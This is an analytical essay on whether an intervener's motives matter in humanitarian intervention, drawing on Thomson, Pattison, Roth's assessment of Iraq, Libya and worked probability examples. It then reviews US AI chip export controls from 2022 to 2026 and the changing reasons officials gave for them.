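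Jeangène Vilmer also judges interventions mainly by their results. Besides Vietnam, he cites Tanzania, which invaded Uganda in 1979 in self-defence and, as a side effect, ended the grave abuses there. He thinks such coincidences are common because "killer regimes are often very bad neighbors". Since nobody knows the results beforehand, he would authorise a war based on its probable effects and reassess it later based on its actual effects and its conduct. The reassessment would include whether the intervener secured the population before the oil wells.

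Jeangène Vilmer sets motives aside mainly because we can't discover them in time. Thomson's reason is stronger, since it would hold even if every cabinet published its private discussions. Someone who accepts only Jeangène Vilmer's reason should give motives more weight whenever there is good evidence of them.

Wheeler's question also differs somewhat from Thomson's. He asked whether an intervention counts as humanitarian and deserves other states' acceptance, whereas she asked what an agent may do. The political theorist Chris Brown blames the label "humanitarian" for drawing attention to the interveners' motives, as if only the pure at heart could qualify.

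### Killing bystanders

Almost any armed rescue will kill innocent people. Just-war theorists usually justify those deaths by the doctrine of double effect. It permits us to cause a bad outcome in pursuit of a good one if the good is proportionate to the bad and we do not intend the bad outcome as an end or as a means. Tesón (2001), in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, makes consistency with double effect part of his definition of a permissible humanitarian intervention.

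If intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, the doctrine of double effect fails, and we lose the usual explanation of why a pilot who hits a factory and kills civilians nearby differs morally from a terrorist who kills the same number on purpose. McMahan says that people who reject the doctrine must become pacifists, accept terrorism or find another way to distinguish the terrorist's act from the pilot's.

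Thomson partly accepts this drawback. She suggests that terror bombing may be wrong because it is mostly, or even always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war. On this view, it might be permissible if it were necessary, which many people will find hard to accept. Scanlon's principle does better, because it rules out killing civilians to spread fear even when the killing would work. However, it is less clear why victory should justify civilian deaths near a bombed factory but not deaths that bring the same victory by frightening people. Scanlon suggests that others have no claim to benefit from a person's death, since each of us has special authority over our own life and body, but he admits that he has no full defence of this idea.

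Some philosophers explain the difference by appealing to the victims' rights. Warren Quinn holds that our rights protect us more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. Frances Kamm denies this, arguing that if the raid would be permissible with a better intention, the children can't point to anything affecting them as a reason against it.

McMahan answers Kamm with an example. A murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are permitted to refuse. Then you realise that the man's organs could save several other people, but the murderer might damage them. So you shoot the man in the head yourself and accept the broken bones. He is no worse off than if you had stood by, yet killing him still seems wrong. If so, a fact about the agent can make an act wrong even when that fact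 makes no difference to what the victim suffers.

This weakens Kamm's argument more than Thomson's. Whether you shoot the man or let someone else do it is a fact about what you do, so an adviser could tell you that it matters without asking you to examine your intentions.

McMahan thought in 2009 that the doctrine of double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers, though he defends it. Even if the doctrine is true, it gives little support to a requirement of right intention. It forbids an intervener to aim at the deaths of bystanders, but it does not forbid other aims. India could have wanted to break up Pakistan without wanting any civilian to die. A government moved only by pity would violate the doctrine if it bombed a school to shock a dictator into stopping a massacre.

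Selfish aims may still affect how many deaths are proportionate. Suppose an intervener bombs a bridge to weaken a rival, killing ten people. The lives saved by the rest of the campaign can't justify those deaths, because bombing the bridge did nothing for the people being rescued. We can reach that verdict without knowing why the intervener bombed it.

### Using people's plight as an opportunity

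A further objection is that a selfish intervener uses the victims. It has wanted to weaken its rival for years, and their suffering gives it the opportunity. Even if it saves them, they may resent that their suffering was useful to it.

Thomson doubts that using people is a special kind of wrong. She imagines a workman on a subway track in the path of a train. He could drag another workman out of an alcove and take his place, crush him by forcing his way into the alcove, or push him in front of the train to stop it. His survival depends on the other man only in the last case, but she thinks all three would be equally bad. If she is right, we object because he kills an innocent person, whether or not he uses him. The opportunistic intervener needs the victims' plight as an excuse, but its plan does not require harming them.

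The case would be different if the intervener demanded something in return from the people it saves. A boatman who rescues a drowning man only after the man promises to sign over his house exploits him. An intervener exploits the people it saves if it demands a naval base while they still depend on its troops. But someone who thinks intentions do not affect permissibility can condemn these demands without appealing to a hidden motive, because the demands are part of what the boatman and the state do.

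Scanlon also recognises that people can wrong others by hiding their intentions. A man confides his plans to run for office to a friend who secretly intends to run for the same post. She wrongs him by letting him go on, because he would not talk so freely if he knew. For Scanlon, the basic wrong is letting the conversation continue on a false understanding, and her intention matters only because that understanding was partly about it.

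The same could happen in a rescue. Suppose a foreign army tells villagers it has come only to protect them, so they hand over their weapons and reveal where their families are hiding. If the army's government plans to annex the district, the army has obtained their cooperation by deceit. It could avoid that wrong by telling them the truth, and they might accept its help anyway. The deceit does not show that the army should have left them to be massacred.

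Interveners can also take advantage of victims by exposing them to danger on the grounds that they stand to gain. *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* argues that these victims do not have weaker protection against being harmed as a side effect, because relief from a wrongful threat is not the kind of benefit that can justify extra risk. A Kosovar refugee had a right to safety before NATO arrived, so the prospect of regaining that safety did not oblige her to accept more danger from NATO's bombs than anyone else. This limit on risk applies equally whether the intervener is compassionate or selfish.

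### A rule that any state could invoke

Objections about double effect and exploitation are reasons to think that a particular intervention is wrong. Defenders of the requirement also appeal to the fear of abuse, which concerns what states would do under a rule that ignored their aims. Such a rule could be dangerous even if every argument above for the selfish intervener is sound. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light on an empty road at night may endanger nobody, but a law that let drivers decide when the road was empty enough would kill people.

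In *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences*, Dobos calls the effects that an intervention has through other people's reactions its mediated consequences. One common fear is that a rescue will weaken respect for sovereignty and encourage unscrupulous states to start wars on the pretence of defending human rights. Dobos challenges the view that such effects make an intervention unjustified, but notes that the fear applies even when interveners have the purest motives. An aggressor looking for a precedent can cite an unselfish war as easily as a selfish one, and can also claim good intentions. A requirement of right intention would therefore not remove the danger.

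A rule that ignored motives could still be strict. It could require public evidence of the killing, an independent judgement that diplomacy had failed, and a date by which the troops must leave or seek new permission. These conditions would hinder an opportunist more than a requirement to declare good intentions would.

Even if self-interest does not make an act wrong, a rule could take account of it because it can distort judgement. Holton argues that war and terrorist attacks can corrupt people's judgement, and that people can guard against this by resolving in a calmer moment not to do certain things, such as torture. He uses this to defend some role for intention against the claim that we should look only outward when deciding what to do. The prospect of profit makes it easier for a government to believe that the killing is bad enough to justify a rescue, that talks have failed and that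 the war will be short. It might therefore resolve never to launch a rescue from which it expects to profit unless states with nothing to gain agree that force is necessary. The pilot can't learn by looking inward whether he may drop his bombs, but he might learn whether he has been honest with himself about the number of children in the hospital.

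## Right intention as evidence of what an intervener will do

The hope of profit can distort a government's judgement about whether to launch a rescue and affect how it fights once the rescue has begun. On the evidence view, intentions and motives matter because they help outsiders predict how the intervener will treat the people it says it came to protect.

Parents hiring a babysitter care whether she likes children because they can't write instructions for everything that might go wrong, and they expect someone who likes children to handle those situations better. A war plan leaves far more undecided. When a town falls sooner than expected or a warlord offers a deal, officials have to improvise, and what they want from the war will probably influence what they do.

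A government that mainly wants to weaken a rival may choose targets to damage the rival's army and tolerate more civilian deaths. It may accept any settlement that leaves the rival weak, whether or not the victims are safe. How long it will stay is harder to predict. It may leave too early if it only wants to defeat the rival, or stay too long if it wants bases or a client government.

Someone who holds the irrelevance view can accept all of this, because treating an intention as evidence of harm doesn't make the intention wrong in itself. Treating motives only as evidence conflicts more sharply with the requirement view, because other evidence can then outweigh them. If a government with doubtful aims put its troops under United Nations command and agreed to a date for leaving, outsiders could reasonably trust it more than a well-meaning government that had promised nothing.

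### Whether motives predict success

James Pattison's *Legitimacy and Humanitarian Intervention* (2006) asks who should intervene when several states or organisations could. He treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, with effectiveness as the most important factor. Effectiveness is how much the intervener is likely to improve people's enjoyment of their basic rights, compared with staying out. He counts the effects on the people it means to help, on its own citizens and on the rest of the world. An intervener that is likely to be ineffective overall cannot be legitimate.

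Other qualities add to an intervener's legitimacy. It should respect limits on the harm it does to civilians, enemy combatants and its own soldiers. Its decisions should reflect the opinions of its own citizens and the people in the country it enters, especially the victims. An intervener can do badly on one of these and still be legitimate enough to act.

Pattison includes a humanitarian intention in his definition of humanitarian intervention, but he denies that it makes an intervener legitimate. A man who tries to break a prisoner out of jail, knowing that he will fail and that the guards will torture her for the attempt, has a good intention but acts wrongly. Pattison also imagines that Zambia would intervene in Burundi for humanitarian reasons and save 10,000 people, while Tanzania would intervene to stop raids across its border and save 10,001. If the two don't differ in any other way,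 he prefers Tanzania, even though its motive is self-interested.

The Burundi example assumes, contrary to the evidence view, that the two states' motives have no effect on how they fight. Pattison considers whether better motives lead to better conduct and doubts that the effect is large. He says that India's intervention in East Pakistan was probably selfish but generally succeeded, while the American intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s was perhaps altruistic but largely failed.

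These two cases show that good motives are neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but motives may still help predict it. Similarly, insurers are right to charge reckless drivers more, even though careful drivers sometimes crash and reckless ones usually get home.

### Roth's assessment of Iraq

Human Rights Watch took no position on the invasion of Iraq before it began. In January 2004 its director, Kenneth Roth, assessed in *War in Iraq* whether the invasion had been a humanitarian intervention.

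Roth said no mainly because he thought that only genocide or comparable mass slaughter, under way or imminent, could justify an intervention without the local government's consent, and nobody had shown that Iraq was preparing one in March 2003. But he also applied further conditions, one of which was that humanitarianism should be the dominant reason for the war, though it need not be the only one. He included this condition because a dominant humanitarian motive "affects numerous decisions made in the course of an intervention and its aftermath". So Roth treated right intention as a requirement, but for the reason that the evidence view gives.

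He found several signs that the motive had been missing in Iraq. One was how little the coalition had prepared for disorder that he thought it should have foreseen. Iraqis had carried out summary executions during the uprisings of 1991, and Kurds whom the government had driven from their homes were likely to return and find Arab settlers living there. Yet the coalition invaded with about 150,000 troops, far fewer than General Shinseki had said the occupation would need, and few of the troops had training in policing. Soldiers who had learned to meet threats with lethal force shot civilians by mistake, which made Iraqis angrier and led to more attacks. The occupation authority then dissolved the Iraqi army instead of prosecuting the guilty and keeping the rest to help restore order.

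Roth credited the coalition with extraordinary care in bombing fixed targets. But all 50 of its air strikes on Iraqi leaders missed, and the evidence of their locations was sometimes so vague that he thought the method bordered on indiscriminate. American ground forces also fired cluster munitions near populated areas, a practice the US Air Force had largely given up after cluster bombs caused about a quarter of the civilian deaths in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

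The last sign was the Bush administration's refusal to support an international tribunal for Saddam's officials. Roth doubted that Iraqi courts could give them fair trials. He thought the administration opposed a tribunal because it detested the International Criminal Court. That court was a separate body and could not have tried most of the crimes, since its jurisdiction began only in July 2002, but a tribunal for Iraq might have made international justice in general more respectable.

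How strongly each of these indicates intention depends on whether a government with other aims would have acted differently. The shortage of troops is weaker evidence than it appears, because a government that wanted only a stable ally also needed order in Baghdad, and the looting served no American interest. Roth himself suggests other explanations, including faith in advanced weapons, reluctance to wait as the summer heat approached, and wishful thinking. A government that sincerely wanted to free the Iraqis could have made the same mistakes.

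The tribunal is better evidence, because the Iraqis' interest in fair trials conflicted with something else the administration wanted, and the administration chose the latter. It is not conclusive, since many Iraqi politicians also wanted to try Saddam in Iraq. The army often fired cluster munitions in response to attacks, so its use of them probably shows how it weighed Iraqi civilians against its own soldiers. That matters a great deal to civilians nearby, but an army that sincerely intends a rescue may also put its own soldiers first.

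The historian Juan Cole replied to Roth the same month in *Humanitarian Grounds for Iraq War?* (Cole 2004). He condemned the way the administration had pursued the war, including its exaggerated intelligence and its disregard for the United Nations Charter, but argued that there had been humanitarian grounds for it. These views are consistent, because a government's conduct is evidence of how far to trust it, while whether the Iraqis' situation justified a rescue is a separate question.

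Roth also considered whether Human Rights Watch should support a war that a state fights for other reasons but that would probably improve human rights. He said it should not, because wars with other goals carry a substantial risk of endangering human rights. This is a sensible policy for an organisation that has to judge many wars with little inside information. It is harder to defend in a case like East Pakistan, where the army was already killing large numbers of people and that known danger was much greater than the suspected danger of a war fought for other goals.

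### Reading an aim from what a state does

If motives help to predict conduct, outsiders need a way to identify them, and the main evidence is conduct. This need not be circular, because an observer can use what an army does in the first town it captures to predict what it will do in the second.

Pattison thinks a state's motives are very hard to establish, but that we can usually work out its intention from what its leaders say, what they decide, and what they have done in the past. Their words are some evidence even if they are insincere, because a government that claims to be protecting people then has to defend its actions in those terms, a point he takes from Wheeler. In the case of Kosovo, he concludes that NATO's intention was clearly humanitarian. Its leaders said repeatedly that they wanted to end the crisis, took decisions that fitted this aim, and had acted similarly in Bosnia.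 A sceptic would reply that they also ruled out a ground invasion, which fits the aim less well.

Some evidence of an intervener's intentions appears only after it has intervened. Jeangène Vilmer would judge an intervener by its choice of weapons, with fragmentation bombs and napalm counting against it, and by whether it occupied the country for longer than necessary, took local resources or mistreated prisoners. He offers these as tests of whether the intervention deserves to be called humanitarian, but they are also signs of what the intervener wanted. Other governments can use them to decide whether to trust the same state next time.

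The war in Libya shows that such signs can be hard to read. In March 2011 troops loyal to Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorise force to protect civilians, and NATO members bombed Qaddafi's forces until shortly after rebels killed him in October.

Bachman (2015), in *R2P’s “Ulterior Motive Exemption” and the Failure to Protect in Libya*, blames the outcome in Libya on the ICISS report for accepting that interveners will have other motives. He argues that a state that joins an intervention because it wants something will try to get it, so the motive becomes one of its intentions. In his account, NATO soon moved from protecting civilians to overthrowing Qaddafi. It kept supporting the rebels while they committed war crimes, refused to investigate the civilian deaths its bombs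 caused, and abandoned the Libyans to the suffering that followed.

His general argument proves too much. A state that wants refugees to stop coming can get what it wants by ending the killing, so its motive gives it no reason to pursue anything else. A motive diverts an intervener from protecting the victims only if satisfying it requires something other than their safety.

Libya may have been such a case. What NATO did when the rebels were the danger is more revealing than its bombing of Qaddafi's forces. In August 2011 militias from the city of Misrata drove out the people of Tawergha, a nearby town of tens of thousands, accusing them of having fought for Qaddafi. The mandate covered all civilians under threat of attack, but NATO did not use force against the militias. Its quick departure after Qaddafi's death is weaker evidence, because the Council had ruled out any foreign occupation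 force. The bombing doesn't show that Libya was such a case, because someone who cared only about Libyan civilians could have concluded that they would never be safe while Qaddafi ruled, just as Cambodians would not have been safe under Pol Pot.

### The inference in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how an observer might combine such signs. All the probabilities are invented. Suppose that an army has just crossed a border, and the observer thinks it equally likely that its aim is mainly protective or mainly something else, so that the odds of a protective aim are 1 to 1. The army then refuses to admit neutral monitors. The observer estimates that a mainly protective intervener would refuse them with probability 0.2 and any other intervener with probability 0.6. To update the odds, she multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities:

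1/1 × 0.2/0.6 = 1/3

The odds are now 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. A week later the army takes casualties to hold open a road along which civilians are escaping. She thinks a protective intervener would do this with probability 0.6 and any other with probability 0.3:

1/3 × 0.6/0.3 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%. The rescue raised her estimate, but by less than the refusal had lowered it, and she still thinks the army's main aim is probably something else.

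The second step is correct only if the two signs are independent once we know the aim. Suppose an army with another aim comes under pressure to look humane after shutting out the monitors, and so becomes more likely to protect civilians where cameras can see it. If this raises the probability that it protects them there from 0.3 to 0.5, and the probability for a protective intervener stays at 0.6, the odds that the aim is protective rise only to 2 to 5, a probability of about 29%.

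Signs can also overlap, and counting each one separately then overstates the evidence. Suppose the army had barred journalists as well as monitors. If a single order for secrecy had excluded both groups, the second refusal would add no evidence, and an observer should leave the odds at 1 to 3. Counting it as a second refusal of the same weight would wrongly lower them to 1 to 9. Several of Roth's signs may have overlapped in this way. The shortage of troops and the lack of trained police could both have come from the same optimistic forecast about how Iraqis would receive the invasion, in which case they are not two separate pieces of evidence about its purpose.

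Even a good estimate of an intervener's aim may not tell us much about what will happen. Suppose that interveners who aim to protect a threatened town keep it safe in 80% of cases, and others do so in 50%. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the aim is protective should expect a 65% chance that the town stays safe. If her estimate of the aim falls to 40%, her forecast falls only to 62%. The townspeople would learn more from the number of soldiers coming. But if the figures were 90% and 10%, the same change in her estimate would lower the forecast from 50% to 42%. How much motives matter in practice therefore depends on how strongly they affect conduct, which is the point Pattison disputes.

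### Self-interest as a source of commitment

Self-interest may also make an intervention more likely to succeed. ICISS thought a benefit at home could help a government persuade its public to support sending troops, and such a benefit may also help keep them there. Pattison finds it plausible that an intervener with a purely humanitarian motive is unlikely to commit enough troops for long enough. He also expects neighbouring states to be more committed than distant ones, since neighbours suffer if the crisis continues.

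Somalia is the usual example. In December 1992 the United States led a large force there to protect food deliveries during a famine and a clan war. The United States had little to gain in Somalia. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital, and within days President Clinton announced that American troops would leave by the end of March 1994.

The genocide in Rwanda began a week after that deadline. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country, and early in 1994 its headquarters had refused to let General Dallaire seize weapons that he believed the killers were storing. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council cut the force to a token presence. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days. Brown remarks that if France or the United States had acted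 effectively to end the genocide, the people it saved would hardly have worried about its reasons.

Both cases support the claim that states without interests at stake give up easily or never start, but they are weaker evidence on whether self-interest would have helped. The Somali operation got food to hungry people in its first phase. The battle in Mogadishu came after the mission had expanded from delivering food to hunting a militia leader, and a more self-interested government might have made the same mistake and persisted in it longer. France did have interests in Rwanda, but its ties were to the government whose officials were directing the genocide, which may be why its troops did less for the survivors than they could have.

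Neighbouring states can be unreliable too. Pattison describes how a Nigerian-led West African force entered Liberia in 1990 and had some success protecting civilians around the capital. But Nigerian troops abused civilians and supplied weapons to some factions, which helped prolong the war.

Iraq shows most clearly that a committed intervener may still fail to protect people. The United States thought its security was at stake, and it stayed for years and accepted far heavier losses than in Somalia, but Iraqis still suffered a civil war. Self-interest can keep an army in a country, but the army will reliably protect people only if that interest depends on their safety. In 1971, India's interest in sending the refugees home depended on the Bengalis' safety, but its interest in dividing Pakistan did not, because India could have divided the country and left them to a new tyrant.

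### What statistical studies have measured

A few famous wars are too small a sample to show how often an intervener's interests harm civilians. Some statistical studies cover many more cases, but the three below use rough proxies for motive.

*International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (Krain 2005) examined the genocides and mass political killings under way between 1955 and 1997. Military interventions that opposed the killers or helped their victims made it more likely that the killing would slow or stop, while impartial ones seemed to have no such effect. This suggests that a selfish state that fights the killers may do more good than a disinterested force that stays neutral. The result doesn't show whether, among states that fight the killers, those with better motives do better, because Krain classified interventions by whom they opposed or helped and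 not by motive.

David Cunningham's *Blocking Resolution* (2010) comes closer to measuring motives. It finds that civil wars since the Second World War lasted substantially longer when an outside state joined in to pursue an agenda separate from the goals of the local parties. Cunningham argues that a settlement then requires the agreement of one more party, which usually suffers less from the fighting and has less to gain from a deal. This supports the evidence view, since longer wars usually mean more suffering. But a war's length is an imperfect measure of harm to civilians, and states with their own agendas may be drawn to wars that would have been long anyway.

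Dursun Peksen (2012), in *Does Foreign Military Intervention Help Human Rights?*, studied how intervention affects abuses by the target country's government. Interventions that supported the government or stayed neutral made killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment more likely, while hostile ones increased only political imprisonment. It made little difference whether the intervener was a liberal democracy or an international organisation. This is discouraging for anyone who takes democracy or multilateral backing as a sign of good intentions, though democracies have strategic aims too.

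For a more direct test, researchers would have to rate each intervener's aims from documents and decisions that predate the outcome. Otherwise, those who know that an intervention went badly will tend to find bad motives behind it.

### Helping in one crisis and ignoring another

Critics often judge an intervener's sincerity by the crises it ignores. Pattison quotes the political scientist Mohammed Ayoob, who thinks that selective interventions lose legitimacy and credibility with many states. Ayoob also thinks selectivity is probably inevitable, because national interests always intrude on decisions about whether to intervene.

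Neither Pattison nor Roth accepts that selectivity makes an intervention wrong. Roth notes that an estimated three million or more people had died in the conflict in eastern Congo, where intervention was late and, compared with Iraq, modest. If the killing in Iraq had been bad enough to justify a war, he says, it would have been callous to abandon the Iraqis because others were also being neglected. Pattison imagines similar crises in Niger and Mali, with oil in Niger but not Mali. The United States could help in both but intervenes only in Niger. He would call that intervention legitimate if it was likely to work, and blame the United States for doing nothing in Mali.

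This seems right as a judgement of the intervention, but it doesn't settle what the choice shows about the intervener, who may have an innocent reason for acting in one place and not elsewhere. In another of Pattison's examples, France could help in Chad but would meet fierce resistance in Algeria because of its history there. No state could fight Russia over Chechnya without risking nuclear war, and an army that is busy in one country may have no troops left for another.

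If none of this applies to Niger and Mali, the choice shows that saving lives was not enough by itself to make the United States intervene. Saving lives may still have been part of the reason, and the oil may only have added enough reason to act. The choice also doesn't show that American troops will treat people in Niger badly. In Pattison's example, the crisis makes the oil hard to reach, so ending it would serve both aims. But if a local militia offered to secure only the wells, accepting would give access to the oil without ending the crisis, and an observer who knew about Mali would have good reason to watch how the United States responded.

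Selectivity is also so common that it barely distinguishes one intervener from another. If, say, 90% of mainly protective interveners and all other interveners have ignored some comparable crisis, learning that a state has done so should lower the odds that it is mainly protective only from even to 9 to 10.

According to *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility* (2020), most writing on selectivity has concerned coercive measures, particularly military intervention. Inconsistency in measures short of war may be more revealing, because a state can't excuse it by pointing to the dangers of war. Roth recalls that after the Anfal campaign the United States gave Baghdad billions of dollars in credits and loan guarantees. He argues that this should not have prevented a later American rescue, because potential victims of genocide should not lose their protection over what their rescuer once did.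 That is a good reason not to forbid the rescue, but a state's past behaviour is still one of Pattison's three guides to its intention, and the credits are evidence that American governments had put other aims ahead of Iraqi lives when the two conflicted. A different president was in office in 2003, but his vice president and secretary of state had both held senior posts in those years.

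## Restrictions on foreign AI development and the reasons given for them

American policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since 2022, and officials have changed their reasons along with it. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of these chips at once. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the best ones on the open market, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The United States can slow AI development in other countries without using force by deciding who may buy the chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces these controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the computing power it needs.

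### The chip controls of October 2022

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in sensitive technologies, as it had long been content to do. In fields such as advanced chips, he said, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also called export controls, which the United States and its allies had used against Russia that year, "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

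Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Its announcement differed in emphasis from Sullivan's speech. BIS said China used such technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve its military planning, and to "commit human rights abuses". One senior official added that China was using its computing power to track its own citizens.

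The controls apply to all of China, not only its armed forces. Officials defended this by citing China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military, which makes it hard to know where a chip will end up. But the controls also slow Chinese companies that build chatbots or look for new drugs. In April 2023 Sullivan denied that the restrictions were a "technology blockade", as Beijing called them, and said they covered only a narrow slice of technology.

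### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen allies and partners could have bought them fairly freely, most other countries could have bought limited numbers, and China and other states under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced proprietary models. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

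The White House gave broader protective reasons for this rule than for the 2022 controls. It warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It also wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". *Nvidia's CEO says it has US approval*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the rule as an attempt to balance national security against the economic interests of chip producers and other countries.

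Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but days earlier President Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the many countries it placed in a second tier. These objections concerned business and diplomacy, not whether the dangers Biden's officials had described were real.

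### Licences for H200-class chips

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but in July it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued on television that such sales would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Like Sullivan, he wanted the United States to stay ahead, but he thought selling some chips would help.

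The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, described denying advanced computing power to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) quotes his post, which added that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for chips of roughly this class case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It attached conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a limit on the number of chips.

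Trump then imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge the tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The official reason for the tariff was the danger of depending on imported chips, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) describes the payment as the government's cut of the sales.

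BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish the applications to sell AI chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

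Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, drawing on Reuters, gives figures for four of the buyers:

- Tencent: 150,000 chips
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD: 4,000

All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes support China's military, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. The listing doesn't show that the military would have used the chips, since Tencent and Alibaba run enormous civilian businesses. But the approvals are hard to reconcile with the reason BIS gave in 2022 for applying its controls to the whole country, which was that civilian buyers might pass technology to the military. Chris McGuire, a former official at the White House's National Security Council, told Korea JoongAng Daily (*U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*) that he doubted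 whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

The records do not show how many of the chips reached China. Nvidia replied that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s there. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales to China, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), so some sales did go through. If the government collected 25% of all that revenue, it received about $600 million, which is very little compared with the federal budget. Revenue is therefore an odd reason to take a serious security risk, although Trump clearly thought the payment was worth publicising.

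### Remote access through data centres abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

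The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres that serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It applies when a data centre provides these companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across all the chips involved. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings.

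A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 760 H200s are therefore enough to reach the threshold, as are about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are rated at about 36,000 units each. This is little computing power by the industry's standards, since leading companies train models on 100,000 chips or more. It is also little compared with what BIS had just approved for China itself, which was more than 1,100 times the threshold even if every chip was an H200. The two policies are legally consistent, because both require a licence and BIS decides each application on its merits. But it is hard to explain why 760 rented chips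 need such close attention if hundreds of thousands can safely go to China.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule exempting systems that only recommend products or content to users. A Chinese shopping site can rent any number of chips to rank its goods, as long as the data centre's operator reports it, but not to train a model that writes text or software. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS thinks are likely to let chips through to China.

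In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the rule should stop foreign actors from using American computing power to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". This wording is much vaguer than the reasons given in 2022, and could cover a missile programme or a successful rival to an American company. BIS also promotes "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes, and uses "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence.

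BIS also made a point of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule came when lawyers and companies expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's handling of chips, so political pressure may also have contributed.

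The rule soon led Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, and Samsung and TSMC reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 18 January and may still change it.

### Sorting the stated aims

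The main reasons that officials gave for each measure fall under five headings:

| Measure | Denying military use | Preventing abuses | Preventing catastrophic misuse or accidents | Keeping a lead | Earning revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | Weapons and military planning | Surveillance and other human rights abuses | Weapons of mass destruction | Sullivan's speech | – |
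| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weapons and cyber operations | Mass surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | AI on "American rails" | – |
| H200 licences and tariff, January 2026 | Conditions on sales | – | – | Chinese dependence on American chips | The 25% payment |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Threats to national security, in general terms | – | – | Global adoption of American technology | – |

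Preventing abuses and preventing catastrophes are protective aims, while earning revenue is a strategic one. Denying military use can be either. An American official may want to spare the people Chinese weapons would kill, or to keep the United States militarily stronger than China. The same control serves both purposes. Keeping a lead is strategic by definition, but someone may want the lead because they think it will make AI safer for everyone.

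Officials have mostly worried about how China would deliberately use AI. They have said much less about accidents, such as a developer losing control of its system. Under the November rule, a company in Beijing counts towards the threshold and one in London does not, however careful or reckless either is.

### Amodei's case for slowing down and restricting chips

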